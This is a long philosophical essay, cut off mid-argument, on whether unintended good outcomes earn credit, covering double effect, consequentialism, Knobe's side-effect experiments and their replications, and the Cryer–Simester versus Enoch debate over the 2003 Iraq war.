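# Whether an unintended good outcome can count as a system's intended benefit

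## What it means to credit a system with a good outcome

An unintended benefit is a good result that nobody was aiming at. Markets, governments, companies, natural selection and machines all produce such results, and people often talk as if these counted in the system's favour. Whether they do is a question for ethics and the theory of action, the part of philosophy that studies what it is to do something on purpose. The question is difficult partly because the word "credit" is imprecise.

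Suppose a town council replaces its dim street lamps with bright ones so that drivers can see people crossing the road. Fewer pedestrians get hurt. Burglaries on the same streets also fall that winter, which nobody had planned, and the local newspaper reports that the new lighting deserves the credit. A reader could interpret that claim in four ways.

### Four senses of credit

The newspaper may only mean that burglars would have broken into more homes if the old lamps had stayed. This is a claim of causal credit, which means that the outcome would not have occurred, or would have been less likely, without the system, whatever the system's purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a similar reading of "consequence", as something that happens if one does an act rather than its alternatives. A claim of causal credit therefore needs an alternative to compare with, which people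 often leave out. The new lamps may have prevented forty burglaries compared with the old lamps, but none compared with a night patrol that the council could have bought with the same money. And if the police started a patrol in the same month, nobody could tell from the burglary figures alone whether the lamps or the patrol made the difference.

Design credit is the claim that people built, chose or kept the system partly to produce the outcome. In this sense the newspaper is wrong, at least about the first winter, because the engineer based the height and spacing of the lamps on what a driver needs to see and would have put them in the same places if burglary did not exist. A later council could make the claim true by keeping the lamps for their effect on burglary, even if the lamps themselves had not changed. Similarly, a lucky effect of a biological trait may in time become its function,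 or what the trait is for.

Praise is the judgement that an agent deserves moral approval for an outcome. The lamps are not agents, so the only candidates for praise are the engineer and the councillors. They may well deserve approval for caring about pedestrians, but it is much less clear that they deserve any for the fall in burglaries, which they never considered.

Justification is the claim that an outcome helps make an action or rule permissible or worth its drawbacks. A town treasurer deciding whether street lamps are worth the electricity bill can count the burglaries they prevent as a benefit, whatever their engineer intended.

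People confuse these claims because all of them are usually true when an action succeeds as intended. When a surgeon's operation saves a patient, she performed it for that purpose, she deserves approval for it, and the saved life justifies the cut. When a benefit is unintended, some of the claims can be true while others are false. This can also happen with an intended outcome. If a council bought lamps to deter burglars but a police patrol did all the deterring, the fall in burglaries would be what the lamps were for, but the lamps would not have caused it.

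### Ends, means and side effects

An agent's end is what she is ultimately trying to achieve. A means is something she brings about to achieve it. The council's end is fewer injuries, and well-lit crossings are its means. Both are intended outcomes. A side effect is an outcome that is neither end nor means, and it may be foreseen or unforeseen. If the councillors had expected the lights to reduce burglaries but voted for them only to protect pedestrians, the fall in burglaries would have been a foreseen side effect. If nobody had thought of it, it would have been unforeseen.

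A condition of action, which is an outcome the agent does not aim at but without which the agent would not have acted, fits badly into this scheme. Suppose the councillors know that the glare will keep residents awake, and that this harm is large enough to put them off. They go ahead because they also know that the same residents will suffer fewer burglaries, which makes up for the lost sleep. They are not putting up the lamps in order to reduce burglary, but they would not put them up without that effect. One sign of the difference is that these councillors would drop the plan if they learned that the lamps would not reduce burglary, whereas people aiming at fewer burglaries would look for another way to get them, perhaps by moving a few lamps.

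The philosopher Lawrence Masek draws a related distinction between "motivating" and "non-motivating" side effects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. The distinction matters for credit because an outcome can influence a decision without being its aim.

### Unintended and unanticipated

Social scientists usually discuss these matters under the heading of "unintended consequences", a phrase that obscures who foresaw what. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton began the modern discussion in 1936 with his essay *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He examined why people who act with a purpose so often fail to foresee the results, and the causes he gave included ignorance, error and ideological blindness. He thought formally organised action was better to study because an organisation ordinarily has to state its purpose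 and procedure, which gives an investigator something to compare the result with.

In the later *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton used "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms, and most social scientists have done so since, but the words differ in meaning. An agent cannot intend an outcome without at least regarding it as possible, so an outcome nobody thought of is also unintended. But an outcome can be anticipated without being intended. For example, a doctor who prescribes a drug expects its side effects and weighs them against the cure, but does not intend them.

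China's one-child policy is a harsher case. Official figures for 2010 put births at 118 boys for every 100 girls, because many families who could have only one child made sure it was a son. The shortage of girls was unintended, as writers on the policy often say, but the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh reported in 2008 that the policymakers had foreseen it, went ahead, and kept the subject out of public debate. A reader who takes "unintended" to mean "unanticipated" will miss that the policymakers made a choice.

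Later critics have made this point about technology. *Unintended by Design*, a paper on the political uses of the term, traces it back to Merton and argues that people use it to dismiss ethical and political concerns. The reference entry *unintended or unanticipated consequences* instead criticizes Merton's 1949 division of such consequences into those that are functional for a given system, dysfunctional for it, or irrelevant to it. The entry raises the question of what they are functional for and whom they are dysfunctional for. Fewer burglaries benefit residents, for example, but presumably reduce locksmiths' business. Timing raises another difficulty, because an effect that nobody knew about when the council bought the lamps cannot explain why it bought them, although it could explain why a later council kept them.

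Blurring the distinction between foreseen benefits and windfalls can lead people to treat a benefit as luck when somebody foresaw it and let it influence the decision, or to credit foresight for a real windfall once everybody has seen it.

### The doctrine of double effect

The best-known principle about the difference between aiming at an effect and foreseeing it is the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect when she could not permissibly cause it as an end or a means. Philosophers usually trace the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century discussion of killing in self-defence. Aquinas observed that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. A man who fights off an attacker may save his own life and kill the attacker while intending only to save his life. He still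 acts unlawfully if he uses more violence than he needs.

Later theologians turned this thought into a set of conditions. Joseph Mangan's version of 1949 and the one in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* differ in wording, but they come to much the same four:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and only permits the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
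4. The good effect gives a weighty enough reason for allowing the bad one.

The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* adds that an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* turns this into a separate fifth condition, that the agent must try to minimise the harm she foresees. It cites Michael Walzer's argument that she must be ready to accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce that harm.

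The standard illustration of the doctrine of double effect compares two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilans to break the enemy's will. A tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Both may expect the same number of deaths and seek the same good end, a quicker victory. The doctrine condemns the terror bomber because the deaths are his means. It may permit the tactical bomber, but only if the remaining conditions hold. The doctrine does not excuse side effects in general, though people often misremember it that way. For example, doctors may not treat kidney stones with potentially lethal doses of opiates merely because they do not intend to kill anyone.

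All of these conditions concern harms. They mention good effects only as reasons for allowing a harm, and in Mangan's wording the agent has to intend those effects. They contain almost nothing about good effects the agent was not aiming at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for a different purpose, describes health officials who vaccinate a region against a deadly disease, foreseeing that the vaccine will kill about one recipient in ten thousand. Suppose we add that the vaccine also protects people against a second disease. Do the lives saved from the second disease help to make the programme permissible?

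If nobody foresaw the benefits against the second disease, they cannot have been anyone's reason for accepting the deaths. If the officials foresaw them without aiming at them, the answer depends on which wording of the fourth condition one follows. The usual version weighs the harm against the intended good, so it excludes these benefits even though it counts unintended deaths. Mangan asks for a "proportionately grave reason", and a foreseen benefit could surely be such a reason without being the purpose of the programme. Writers in this tradition had little reason to settle the question, since they wanted to know when a well-meaning person may do something terrible.

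The doctrine is even less useful for the street lamps, because no grave harm is in question. Its four conditions determine when a person may cause harm, not who deserves approval for a benefit. An unintended benefit may deserve less credit, but the conditions don't support inferring this from the fact that an unintended harm is easier to excuse.

Critics of double effect such as T. M. Scanlon and David McCarthy argue that an agent's intentions do not affect the permissibility of her act in the way the doctrine requires, but instead bear on how well she deliberated. If they are right, intention may similarly affect whether an agent deserves praise for a good outcome, but not whether that outcome helps justify the act. The engineer would then get no praise for the prevented burglaries, though the treasurer could count all of them in the justification. Defenders of double effect will dispute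 Scanlon and McCarthy's claim about permissibility, because they think the bomber's intention is part of what makes the bombing wrong.

### What a consequentialist assesses

Consequentialism is the family of views on which actions or rules are right or wrong according to the value of their consequences. A consequentialist can count an unintended benefit, because an avoided burglary is worth the same whether or not anyone planned to avoid it. Consequentialists disagree about which consequences to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists among the classic utilitarians' claims that rightness depends on an act's actual consequences, not on those that the agent foresaw or intended, or that were foreseeable or likely. Other consequentialists use expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

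Reducing Suffering's *instrumental judgment and expectational consequentialism* gives an example in which Bob must choose between two medical procedures for a patient. Option A causes 10 minutes of pain for certain. Option B causes no pain with probability 0.9 and 20 minutes with probability 0.1, so the expected pain is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes. Bob chooses B, and the patient suffers 20 minutes of pain. He acted correctly by expected value, even though the patient would have had less pain under A.

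The reverse of this example is an unearned good outcome. A careless colleague picks A on the same bad day without looking at the odds, and his patient suffers for 10 minutes instead of the 20 that B would have caused. He did the right thing if we judge by actual consequences, but by expected value he chose badly and got lucky.

The same reasoning applies to the lamps once their costs and benefits are given in money. Suppose the lamps cost £100,000 a year, the protection of pedestrians is worth £80,000 and the avoided burglaries are worth £50,000. The town gains £30,000 a year, since 80 + 50 − 100 = 30. But a council that had no reason to expect any effect on burglary would have calculated 80 − 100 = −20, and should have voted no. If *p* is the probability of the burglary effect on the evidence available at the vote, the plan was worth adopting only if 80 + 50*p* was at least 100, which means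 that *p* had to be at least 0.4. The value of *p* depends on whose evidence one uses. If the council could have learned of the effect by telephoning the police, then the available evidence included what the police knew.

A 2024 post on Econlib, an economics website, describes a dispute over whether a policy can be defended in advance on the grounds that unforeseen effects are often good. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, the economist Albert Hirschman held that deliberate social action only occasionally leads to perverse results and that many side effects are welcome. The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman replied in *Power Without Knowledge* that Hirschman was relying on a tally of successes and failures when the reliability of such tallies was itself in dispute. He added that if nobody knows whether unforeseen effects tend to be good or bad, a policy that depends on their being good rests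 on hope, as a policy picked at random would. A defender needs some reason, drawn from how the system works, to expect its side effects to tend to be good.

Friedman's reply is strong against experts who claim to know that a policy will do more good than harm overall. It is weaker against a council that claims only that the visible benefits exceed the visible costs and treats the unseen effects as equally likely to help or hurt. It does not apply to the treasurer, who is looking back at burglaries that did not happen.

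Consequentialists also assess an act separately from the agent's motive and from any general rule that covers the act. The verdicts may differ, since a selfish vote can be the right vote. This separation is useful for assessing systems such as markets, which have no motives. In *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited*, the philosopher Philip Pettit recalls his earlier argument that it is hard to avoid being a consequentialist about institutions, as distinct from the agents whose choices ethics addresses. People choosing between two ways of lighting a town or running a market mostly compare results. This comparison helps justify their choice but does not show that anyone deserves praise.

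### Praise as an act with its own effects

Utilitarians can judge praise, like any other act, by its effect on general happiness. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, thought that people need both praise and blame to do their duty as well as they can. He concluded that it is reasonable to praise conduct that tends to produce more happiness than an average person's would in the same circumstances, and to praise a motive or character trait when the world would gain from having more of it. He accepted that one may therefore admire a motive and still disapprove of what it led to in a particular case. The twentieth-century utilitarian J. J. C. Smart likewise distinguished the usefulness of an act from the usefulness of praising it.

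On this account, the engineer deserves little praise for the drop in burglaries, because Sidgwick ties praise to the tendency of conduct, and one lucky winter is not a tendency. Praising luck would not produce more of it, but praising a council for checking its projects for unexpected effects, and keeping the good ones going, might well encourage more of that work. The same reasoning suggests withholding praise from useful things that people are already inclined to do, since extra encouragement would have little effect. A shopkeeper who lights his window to sell shoes also makes the pavement safer, but he would do it without praise.

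Many people will feel that a utilitarian account of praise leaves out desert. If praising an undeserving engineer would inspire a generation of good ones, a utilitarian has a reason to praise her, and it seems not to matter that she did nothing to earn it. A utilitarian can answer that a habit of praising people for things they did not do would soon make praise worthless. That is a reason to tie praise to desert in practice, but it does not explain desert in the critic's sense, so the two sides still disagree.

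### Four questions for any case

Anyone who wants to test a claim of credit can put four questions to the facts.

1. Did the system make the difference?
2. Who foresaw the outcome?
3. Did it influence the choice of action or design?
4. Did it later become a reason to keep the system?

Asking whether the system made a difference to the outcome tests whether it deserves causal credit, and the other senses of credit mostly depend on that one. For example, avoided burglaries cannot justify the lamps if a patrol prevented them.

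The question about foresight has to specify who foresaw the outcome, because the people around a system know different things. The engineer may have had no idea about burglars while the police officer at the back of the hall was certain. Records from the time are the best place to look for the answer. One reader of the Econlib post, writing about life in organisations, remarked that people generally try to claim a good unintended consequence as part of the plan.

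Foreseeing an outcome does not show that it influenced the choice. The councillors who heard the officer and still voted with only pedestrians in mind foresaw the fall in burglaries but gave it no weight, while the prospect of that fall decided the votes of the councillors worried about glare. If somebody had moved a lamp from a crossing to a dark alley to deter thieves, the fall would have been intended, and the newspaper would have been right from the start to credit the design.

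The reason for keeping a system can change over time. Suppose that five years later, the town closes those streets to cars. The lamps are no longer needed to help drivers see people, so the council considers switching them off, but it leaves them on because of the burglary figures. Deterring burglars is then part of the reason the town keeps the lamps, though the engineer deserves no more praise for it than she did before.

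## The chairman who did not care: how people judge good and bad side effects

The best-known evidence on how people judge side effects comes from Joshua Knobe's *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). Knobe gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan public park one of two short stories at random. In the harm story, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment", adds that he only wants to make as much profit as he can, and gives the order to start. The programme then harms the environment. The help story is almost word for word the same, with "help" in place of "harm".

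Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, and said whether he had intentionally harmed or helped the environment. Each story had 39 readers, according to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which rebuilds the experiment for simulated participants. In the harm group, 82% (32 people) said he had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of the help group (9 people) said he had helped it intentionally. This difference is now known as the Knobe effect, or the side-effect effect.

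The result is puzzling because the chairman's state of mind seems to be the same in both stories. He aims at profit, foresees the effect on the environment, and is indifferent to it. Both the harm and the help are therefore foreseen side effects, and in the strict sense he intended neither. "Intentionally" may be a looser word than "intended", and philosophers already disagreed about whether people ever bring about side effects intentionally. Michael Bratman had held that they sometimes do. Alfred Mele had held that they never do, but withdrew that view after seeing an early version of Knobe's paper. But a rule that covered all foreseen side effects would give the same answer in both stories.

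To check whether people were reacting to something peculiar to companies and pollution, Knobe tried a military story on 42 other people in the park. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill orders a squad to the top of it. In one version, the move puts the soldiers in the line of fire and some of them die. In the other, it takes them out of the line of fire and saves them. 77% said that the lieutenant intentionally put the soldiers in danger, and 30% said that he intentionally took them out of it.

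Across the two experiments, participants gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 points of blame and the helpful ones 1.4 points of praise. People who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to call the side effect intentional. Knobe suggested that people might call harmful side effects intentional more often than helpful ones because they are readier to blame than to praise.

### Replications and exceptions

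Knobe's sample of 78 people in a park was small and unrepresentative. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) tested slightly shortened versions of the chairman stories on a random sample of people living in private households in Germany. It analysed 2,295 answers, 1,152 to the harm story and 1,143 to the help story. In the harm group, 90.5% said that the chairman had acted intentionally, compared with 7.5% in the help group. The gap of 83 percentage points is well above the 59 points in Knobe's experiment and larger than in nearly all the studies in between.

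The German study also shows how ratings of blame and praise relate to answers about intention. Its scale ran from 1 to 6, so its averages are not directly comparable with Knobe's.

| Answer about intention | Average blame for the harm | Average praise for the help |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | 5.34 (1,042 people) | 3.90 (86 people) |
| Not intentional | 3.70 (110 people) | 2.32 (1,057 people) |
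| Everyone | 5.18 | 2.44 |

People who called the effect intentional gave about a point and a half more blame or praise than people who did not, and the difference was almost as large for praise as for blame. But even among people who gave the same answer about intention, blame exceeded praise by about 1.4 points, so judgments of intention cannot explain the whole gap between blame and praise. The 110 people who thought the harm was unintentional blamed the chairman nearly as much as the 86 who thought the help was intentional praised him.

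The gap in answers about intention varied between groups. It was about 11 points wider among people in managerial jobs than among others. It was also about 5 points wider among women than among men, though the evidence for this was weak. The gap was about 20 points narrower among first-generation immigrants than among native Germans, 13 points narrower among people with children under nine, and 7 points narrower among members of religious communities. Personality traits made no detectable difference to these answers.

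These differences add up. For men who were first-generation immigrants, belonged to a religious community and had young children, the statistical model predicted a 71% chance that they would call the harm intentional and a 43% chance that they would call the help intentional. For native German women in managerial jobs with no religious affiliation, the figures were 97% and 1%. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues looked at many characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons, and present the group differences as hypotheses for other researchers to check.

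At least one study has failed to find the effect. In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh gave 416 Iranian university students sixteen stories, eight about harm and eight about help, and none showed Knobe's pattern. Only 26 students read each story, but that is enough to detect a gap anywhere near the German one, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference must come from the stories or the students. The German figures for the chairman still stand, but this result is a reason not to assume that the effect will appear for every side effect in every country.

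### Is there a moral element in the word?

*Assessing the Knobe Effect in Autistic and Non-Autistic Individuals* (Hernández-Conde and Vicente, 2025) reviews more than twenty years of proposed explanations and reports no consensus on the cause. The leading explanation is still Knobe's. In a companion paper, *Intentional action in folk psychology*, he reported four more experiments and concluded that ideas of good and bad play some part in people's concept of intentional action. On this view, "intentionally" is a little like "rude", a word that both describes and evaluates what someone did, so people who say the chairman intentionally harmed the environment are using the word correctly.

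In support of this view, the asymmetry persists when researchers ask about intention using other verbs, such as "decide" or "oppose". People are also more willing to say that the chairman knew he would harm the environment than that he knew he would help it. Some philosophers have blamed this second asymmetry on careless thinking about the harm story, but neither asymmetry seems to be just a mistake. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026) describes three experiments that should have reduced such carelessness by showing people both stories together, testing how reflectively they think, and explaining the effects to them. The paper uses the results to argue against the view that the asymmetries are errors.

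If the concept contains an evaluation, the evaluation may not be specifically moral. *What is the cognitive basis of the side‐effect effect?* reports six experiments, the first of which found that the effect extends to some descriptive norms, which concern what people usually do rather than what they ought to do. Hernández-Conde and Vicente wrote a story about a mayor who installs modern street furniture and does not care whether it makes the city uglier or more attractive. In earlier work, they had found that people responded differently to such stories than to the one about the chairman, apparently because a badly designed bench is less serious than pollution.

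The philosopher Frank Hindriks proposed a more exact rule: a side effect counts as intentional only if the agent saw it as a reason not to act but did not care. The rule fits the two chairmen well, since pollution is a reason not to act and a cleaner environment is not. Florian Cova tested the rule in two studies and concluded that it fails as it stands, but thought later accounts could keep its main insight.

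### Are people only expressing blame?

The philosophers Adams and Steadman argued that people's answers tell us little about the concept of intentional action. They suspect that people disapprove of the chairman's indifference and want to blame him for it, and that saying "he did it intentionally" is just a forceful way to do so. Wagner (2014) points out in *Explaining the Knobe effect* that this doesn't solve the puzzle, because it doesn't explain why people blame one indifferent chairman but don't praise the other.

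If people say "intentionally" only to express blame, the effect should disappear once they can condemn the chairman without using the word. Lindauer and Southwood reported in 2021 that they had made it disappear. In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler tested that interpretation in three studies and rejected it. The German survey is also relevant, although it was not designed as a test. Respondents were asked about blame first, so they could give the chairman the top score for blame before they reached the question about intention. Nine in ten still said that he had acted intentionally. The desire to blame may push some answers upwards, but it is hard to believe that respondents said "intentionally" because they had no other way to express blame.

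### Do "harm" and "help" ask for different things?

Knobe's stories change the outcome from bad to good by changing the verb from "harm" to "help", and these verbs may differ in more than moral tone. O'Brien (2015), in *Side effects and asymmetry in act-type attribution*, argues that a person must meet certain psychological conditions to count as helping, but can harm whether they mean well or ill. Suppose a man shoves past a stranger to catch a train and happens to push her clear of a falling roof tile. He has benefited her, but many people would hesitate to say he helped her. If he had pushed her under the tile, few would hesitate to say he harmed her. On O'Brien's account, people deny that the chairman intentionally helped because he did not help at all, so the experiment shows nothing special about the word "intentionally".

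The philosopher Joshua Shepherd varied what the agent said about the side effect. The agent's attitude changed people's answers about helping but did not significantly change their answers about harming. Wagner reports that when the chairman still wanted profit above all but called the environmental benefit great news, 62.5% of participants said he had helped intentionally, compared with 33.75% when he did not care. Answers about harm depended on how bad the harm was. When a city planner's clean-up of toxic waste poisoned the groundwater, 68.4% called that intentional, compared with 47.5% when the clean-up raised joblessness.

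However, the verbs cannot be the whole explanation. Knobe asked whether the lieutenant intentionally put soldiers in the line of fire or, in the other version, intentionally took them out of it. Moving a squad out of the line of fire doesn't require kindness, yet the answers to the two versions still differed by 47 points.

A related explanation is that people interpret the whole question differently, not just the verb, depending on whether the side effect is harmful or helpful. Laurent, Reich and Skorinko tested this in four experiments, reported in *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* (2020). When the side effect was harmful, participants thought they were being asked whether the chairman acted intentionally while knowing that harm would follow. When it was helpful, they thought they were being asked whether helping was itself his intentional action, or why he acted. Laurent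 and colleagues found that these interpretations helped to explain the answers, and they doubt that the asymmetry reveals much about the concept of intentional action.

If they are right, the majority in both groups may be correct. The harm group is answering whether the chairman foresaw the harm, which he did, and the help group is answering whether he aimed to help, which he did not. This doesn't explain why people switch questions. They may do so because knowledge is usually enough for blame but not for praise, so they ask what he foresaw when judging blame and what he aimed at when judging praise. In that case morality would still shape the answers, even if the concept of intention had no moral content.

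### Is the effect cultural?

The psychologist Cory Clark and three colleagues compared Americans with Indians, whose culture, they say, puts more weight on the duty to help others. Roughly 80 to 85% of both groups said the chairman intentionally harmed the environment. Indians were about five times as likely as Americans to say he intended to help it, and the researchers traced this difference to Indians' stronger belief that helpful actions deserve praise. They found a similar pattern when the chairman's decision led to 50 people being hired or fired. When the side effect was morally neutral, such as moving a meeting from Tuesday to Wednesday, the two groups agreed.

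The neutral cases show that the Indian participants were not simply readier to call everything intentional. The study also suggests that the wish to praise can lead people to judge an outcome intentional, just as the wish to blame can. The German data complicate this, because first-generation immigrants were about 11 points more likely than natives to say that the chairman intentionally helped, but they gave him no more praise. A belief that he deserved more praise therefore does not seem to explain the difference. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues mention differences in moral norms and in command of the language as possible causes.

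They also conclude from the variation between groups that there is almost certainly no one true explanation of the effect. That conclusion is too strong, because people with different values could reach different answers by the same mental process, as Clark's account implies.

### Robots, companies and language models

Researchers have also tested how people judge machines. In *You Did That on Purpose!*, Kegel and Ghanem (2024) compared a human, a humanoid robot (roughly human in shape) and an android robot (built to pass for human). They found the Knobe effect for the human and the android but not for the humanoid, and they suggest that the effect becomes more relevant as robots become more human-like. That is plausible, but finding the effect for one robot and not the other does not alone show that people judge the two differently. The explanations that Kegel and Ghanem took from earlier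 research also did not account for the effect in the android.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 Americans about a potato farm where a new fertiliser pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that can make its own decisions uses the fertiliser. The agent knows about the pollution in some versions but not in others. The season is either dry, so that many people fall ill, or so rainy that nobody does.

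Blame depended most on whether the agent knew about the pollution. Participants attributed similar knowledge and desires to the employee, the company and the robot, and they blamed the company about as much as the employee. But when people fell ill, they blamed the robot less than either. They even blamed a robot that knew about the pollution less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented the harm. Stuart and Kneer's preferred explanation is that people start looking for a responsible human when somebody gets hurt.

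The company's result is the most useful for judging systems because it shows that people readily treat an organisation as able to know things and be at fault. It does not show that they would credit an organisation for a benefit, since the best outcome in the story was that a harm did not happen, which left participants nothing to praise. Later experiments on credit for AI-written text have examined praise more directly.

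*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tested language models on stories with good and bad side effects. Models that had only been pretrained to predict text rated both kinds about equally intentional. After finetuning, which is further training that shapes how a model responds, every model rated the bad side effects as more intentional. People in an earlier study had also done so, with average ratings of 7.62 for bad side effects and 4.47 for good ones. A language model's agreement with the human majority therefore depends on how its developers trained it, and should not count as independent evidence about what the chairman did.

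### Why the majority view does not settle who deserves praise

Most people in these studies give an indifferent benefactor little praise, but this does not show that he deserves little. Knobe himself warned that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal", even on whether side effects are intentional, and it has still less authority on what people deserve. Americans and Indians disagree about the same chairman. One group may be mistaken, or what he deserves may depend on what his society expects of him, and we cannot determine which by counting answers.

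Judging praise and blame by intention can also be circular. We normally use intention to decide how much credit or blame someone should get, and Clark notes that many legal systems make punishment depend on it. But if people's views about praise and blame influence whether they call an effect intentional, that label is not independent evidence for those views. Someone who argues that the chairman deserves no praise because he did not help intentionally may only be repeating the judgement that he deserves no praise.

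Wagner makes a better argument, based directly on the chairmen's attitudes. She argues that both have the same fault, since each puts profit above the environment when he ought not to. She counts blaming one and withholding praise from the other as negative judgements of the same bad priorities. The outcome only determines which response we can give. If she is right, people treat the two chairmen more alike than the percentages suggest. This is a moral argument, and its strength does not depend on how the surveys came out. The philosopher Sven Nyholm also reads the effect normatively, as bearing on what people ought to get credit for.

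Wagner's argument applies to people who do not care about a benefit, and not every unintended benefit comes from such a person. Shepherd's chairman is pleased about the environment, and most participants said that he helped it intentionally. But he would apparently have started the programme even without that benefit. None of these stories features a chairman who would have cancelled the programme if it had not helped the environment. Such a chairman would seem to deserve more praise than one who is merely pleased about the benefit, because his decision would have depended on it.

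## The Iraq war of 2003: can humanitarian side effects justify the use of force?

Governments, like company chairmen, can foresee good effects of their decisions without aiming at them. In a speech in Glasgow on 15 February 2003, about a month before British troops entered Iraq, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said that war would free Iraqis from Saddam Hussein's brutal rule. "It is not the reason we act", he said, because the reason had to come from the United Nations mandate on weapons of mass destruction. But he thought it was why Britain could act with a clear conscience. After the invasion, the coalition searched for the weapons for more than a year without finding any, and British ministers talked more and more about the benefits to Iraqis.

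In *Iraq and the Use of Force* (2006), Cryer and Simester argued that the war's humanitarian benefits could not justify the invasion, because Britain and Australia did not invade to achieve them. The philosopher David Enoch replied in the same issue of the journal. Their dispute is about whether a good side effect can ever justify an act that would otherwise be wrong.

### The reasons that Britain and Australia gave

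The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other. Most international lawyers recognise only two exceptions, self-defence and authorisation by the Security Council. Britain and Australia relied on authorisation, and their argument ran through three resolutions:

1. Resolution 678, passed after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, allowed states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary measures".
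2. Resolution 687 suspended that permission in 1991 and set the terms of a ceasefire, which included Iraqi disarmament under UN verification.
3. Resolution 1441, of November 2002, found Iraq in "material breach" of those terms, offered it a last opportunity to comply and warned of "serious consequences".

Britain argued that Iraq's continued breach revived the original permission to use force once the Council had met to consider the matter, so no further vote was necessary. Cryer and Simester find this unconvincing. France and Russia had insisted on removing language from Resolution 1441 that would have authorised force automatically, and several states said they were voting for it only because it did not lead to war without another resolution.

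Neither government offered humanitarian intervention as a legal ground. This was odd in Britain's case, because it had defended NATO's 1999 bombing over Kosovo on that ground. Cryer and Simester judge that repression in Iraq was at least as serious as in Kosovo. Blair cited the suffering of Iraqis only in what he called the moral case. The Australian prime minister, John Howard, said that disarmament had always been the main goal, though he added that the end of the regime would be a chance to lessen that suffering. By the governments' own account, then, the humanitarian benefit was a foreseen side effect.

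### Why Cryer and Simester exclude the benefit

Cryer and Simester take self-defence as their model of a justification. Suppose a man shoots someone who is trying to kill him. To justify the shooting, he needs a good enough reason, which means his response must be directed at the source of the threat and in proportion to it. He must also have fired to save his life. If he knew about the attack but fired only to collect an inheritance, the attack does not justify the shooting.

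The governments that invaded Iraq had to justify both the invasion, which they intended, and the killing of civilians, which they foresaw but did not intend. Cryer and Simester apply a different test to each. An intended wrong can be justified only by the end for which the agent did it, so the justification for the invasion depends entirely on the argument about the resolutions. A harmful side effect is justified if it was reasonable to run the risk, which depends on everything the act was likely to do, including good effects that nobody sought. Blair and Howard could therefore properly weigh the relief of Iraqis against the civilian deaths, but they could not use it to defend the decision to invade.

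Cryer and Simester illustrate the difference with the terror bomber and the bomber who attacks a munitions factory. They suppose that the enemy is also committing atrocities against its own citizens, which its defeat would end, but that neither bomber is fighting for that purpose. The munitions bomber can count the end of the atrocities against the deaths of people living near the factory. But they write that although "sometimes the end may justify the means", a side effect cannot. The terror bomber therefore cannot count the end of the atrocities in favour of killing civilians, even if the two raids cause the same number of deaths.

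Cryer and Simester reason that law and morality forbid particular acts, such as killing or invading, and not just unreasonable behaviour in general. An exception such as self-defence permits a forbidden act only for a certain purpose. It does not cover someone who acts for another purpose, and Cryer and Simester see no reason to extend it further than necessary. They add that a state is being hypocritical when it cites a benefit that did not motivate it.

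They think the same holds for praise, and borrow an example from the philosopher Eric D'Arcy. A man knows that a candidate for high office once belonged to an extremist organisation but left long ago. He says nothing, and the candidate gets the post. His silence may be to his credit, but not if he kept quiet so he could blackmail the candidate later.

### Doing the right thing for the wrong reason

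Enoch (2006), in *Ends, Means, Side-Effects, and Beyond*, says he does not know whether the war did more humanitarian good than harm, but assumes for the sake of argument that it did. He leaves the law aside and asks what would follow morally if the benefits were real and large enough.

Enoch first separates the permissibility of an act from the blameworthiness of the person who does it. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and it is permissible for a bystander to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Enoch thinks that a bystander who turns it because he hates the one and does not care about the five may be as blameworthy as a murderer, but that turning the trolley is still permissible. In the same way, if humanitarian reasons were enough to permit an invasion of Iraq, Britain's invasion was permissible even if Britain had poor reasons for it.

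To test this, suppose a second bystander could stop the man from turning the trolley. Most people would presumably say that she should let him, since five people will die if she interferes. But this does not quite prove Enoch's point, because it may be wrong to prevent an act that the agent has no right to do. Cryer and Simester could say that the man wrongs the person he kills, whether or not anyone should stop him.

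People easily confuse permissibility with blameworthiness. Roughley, in *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, complains that advocates of double effect have often confused a principle about whether an agent may bring about a bad result with one about how far the result can be attributed to her. Cryer and Simester use the single word "justification", and Enoch takes them to be talking mainly about blame. On that reading, much of the disagreement disappears. Both sides could say that a government which invaded for bad reasons deserves blame even if someone with better reasons could have ordered the same invasion, though they still disagree about whether the invasion was wrong.

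### Benefits that an agent requires but does not seek

Enoch's main objection is that Cryer and Simester leave out conditions of action, such as the fall in burglaries for the councillors who worried about glare. He gives the example of buying a car to drive to work and take his daughter to kindergarten. He would not have bought the car if the price had been much higher. The low price is part of why he bought it, and the first thing he would mention if a friend accused him of wasting money, but it was neither his goal nor a means of getting anybody to kindergarten.

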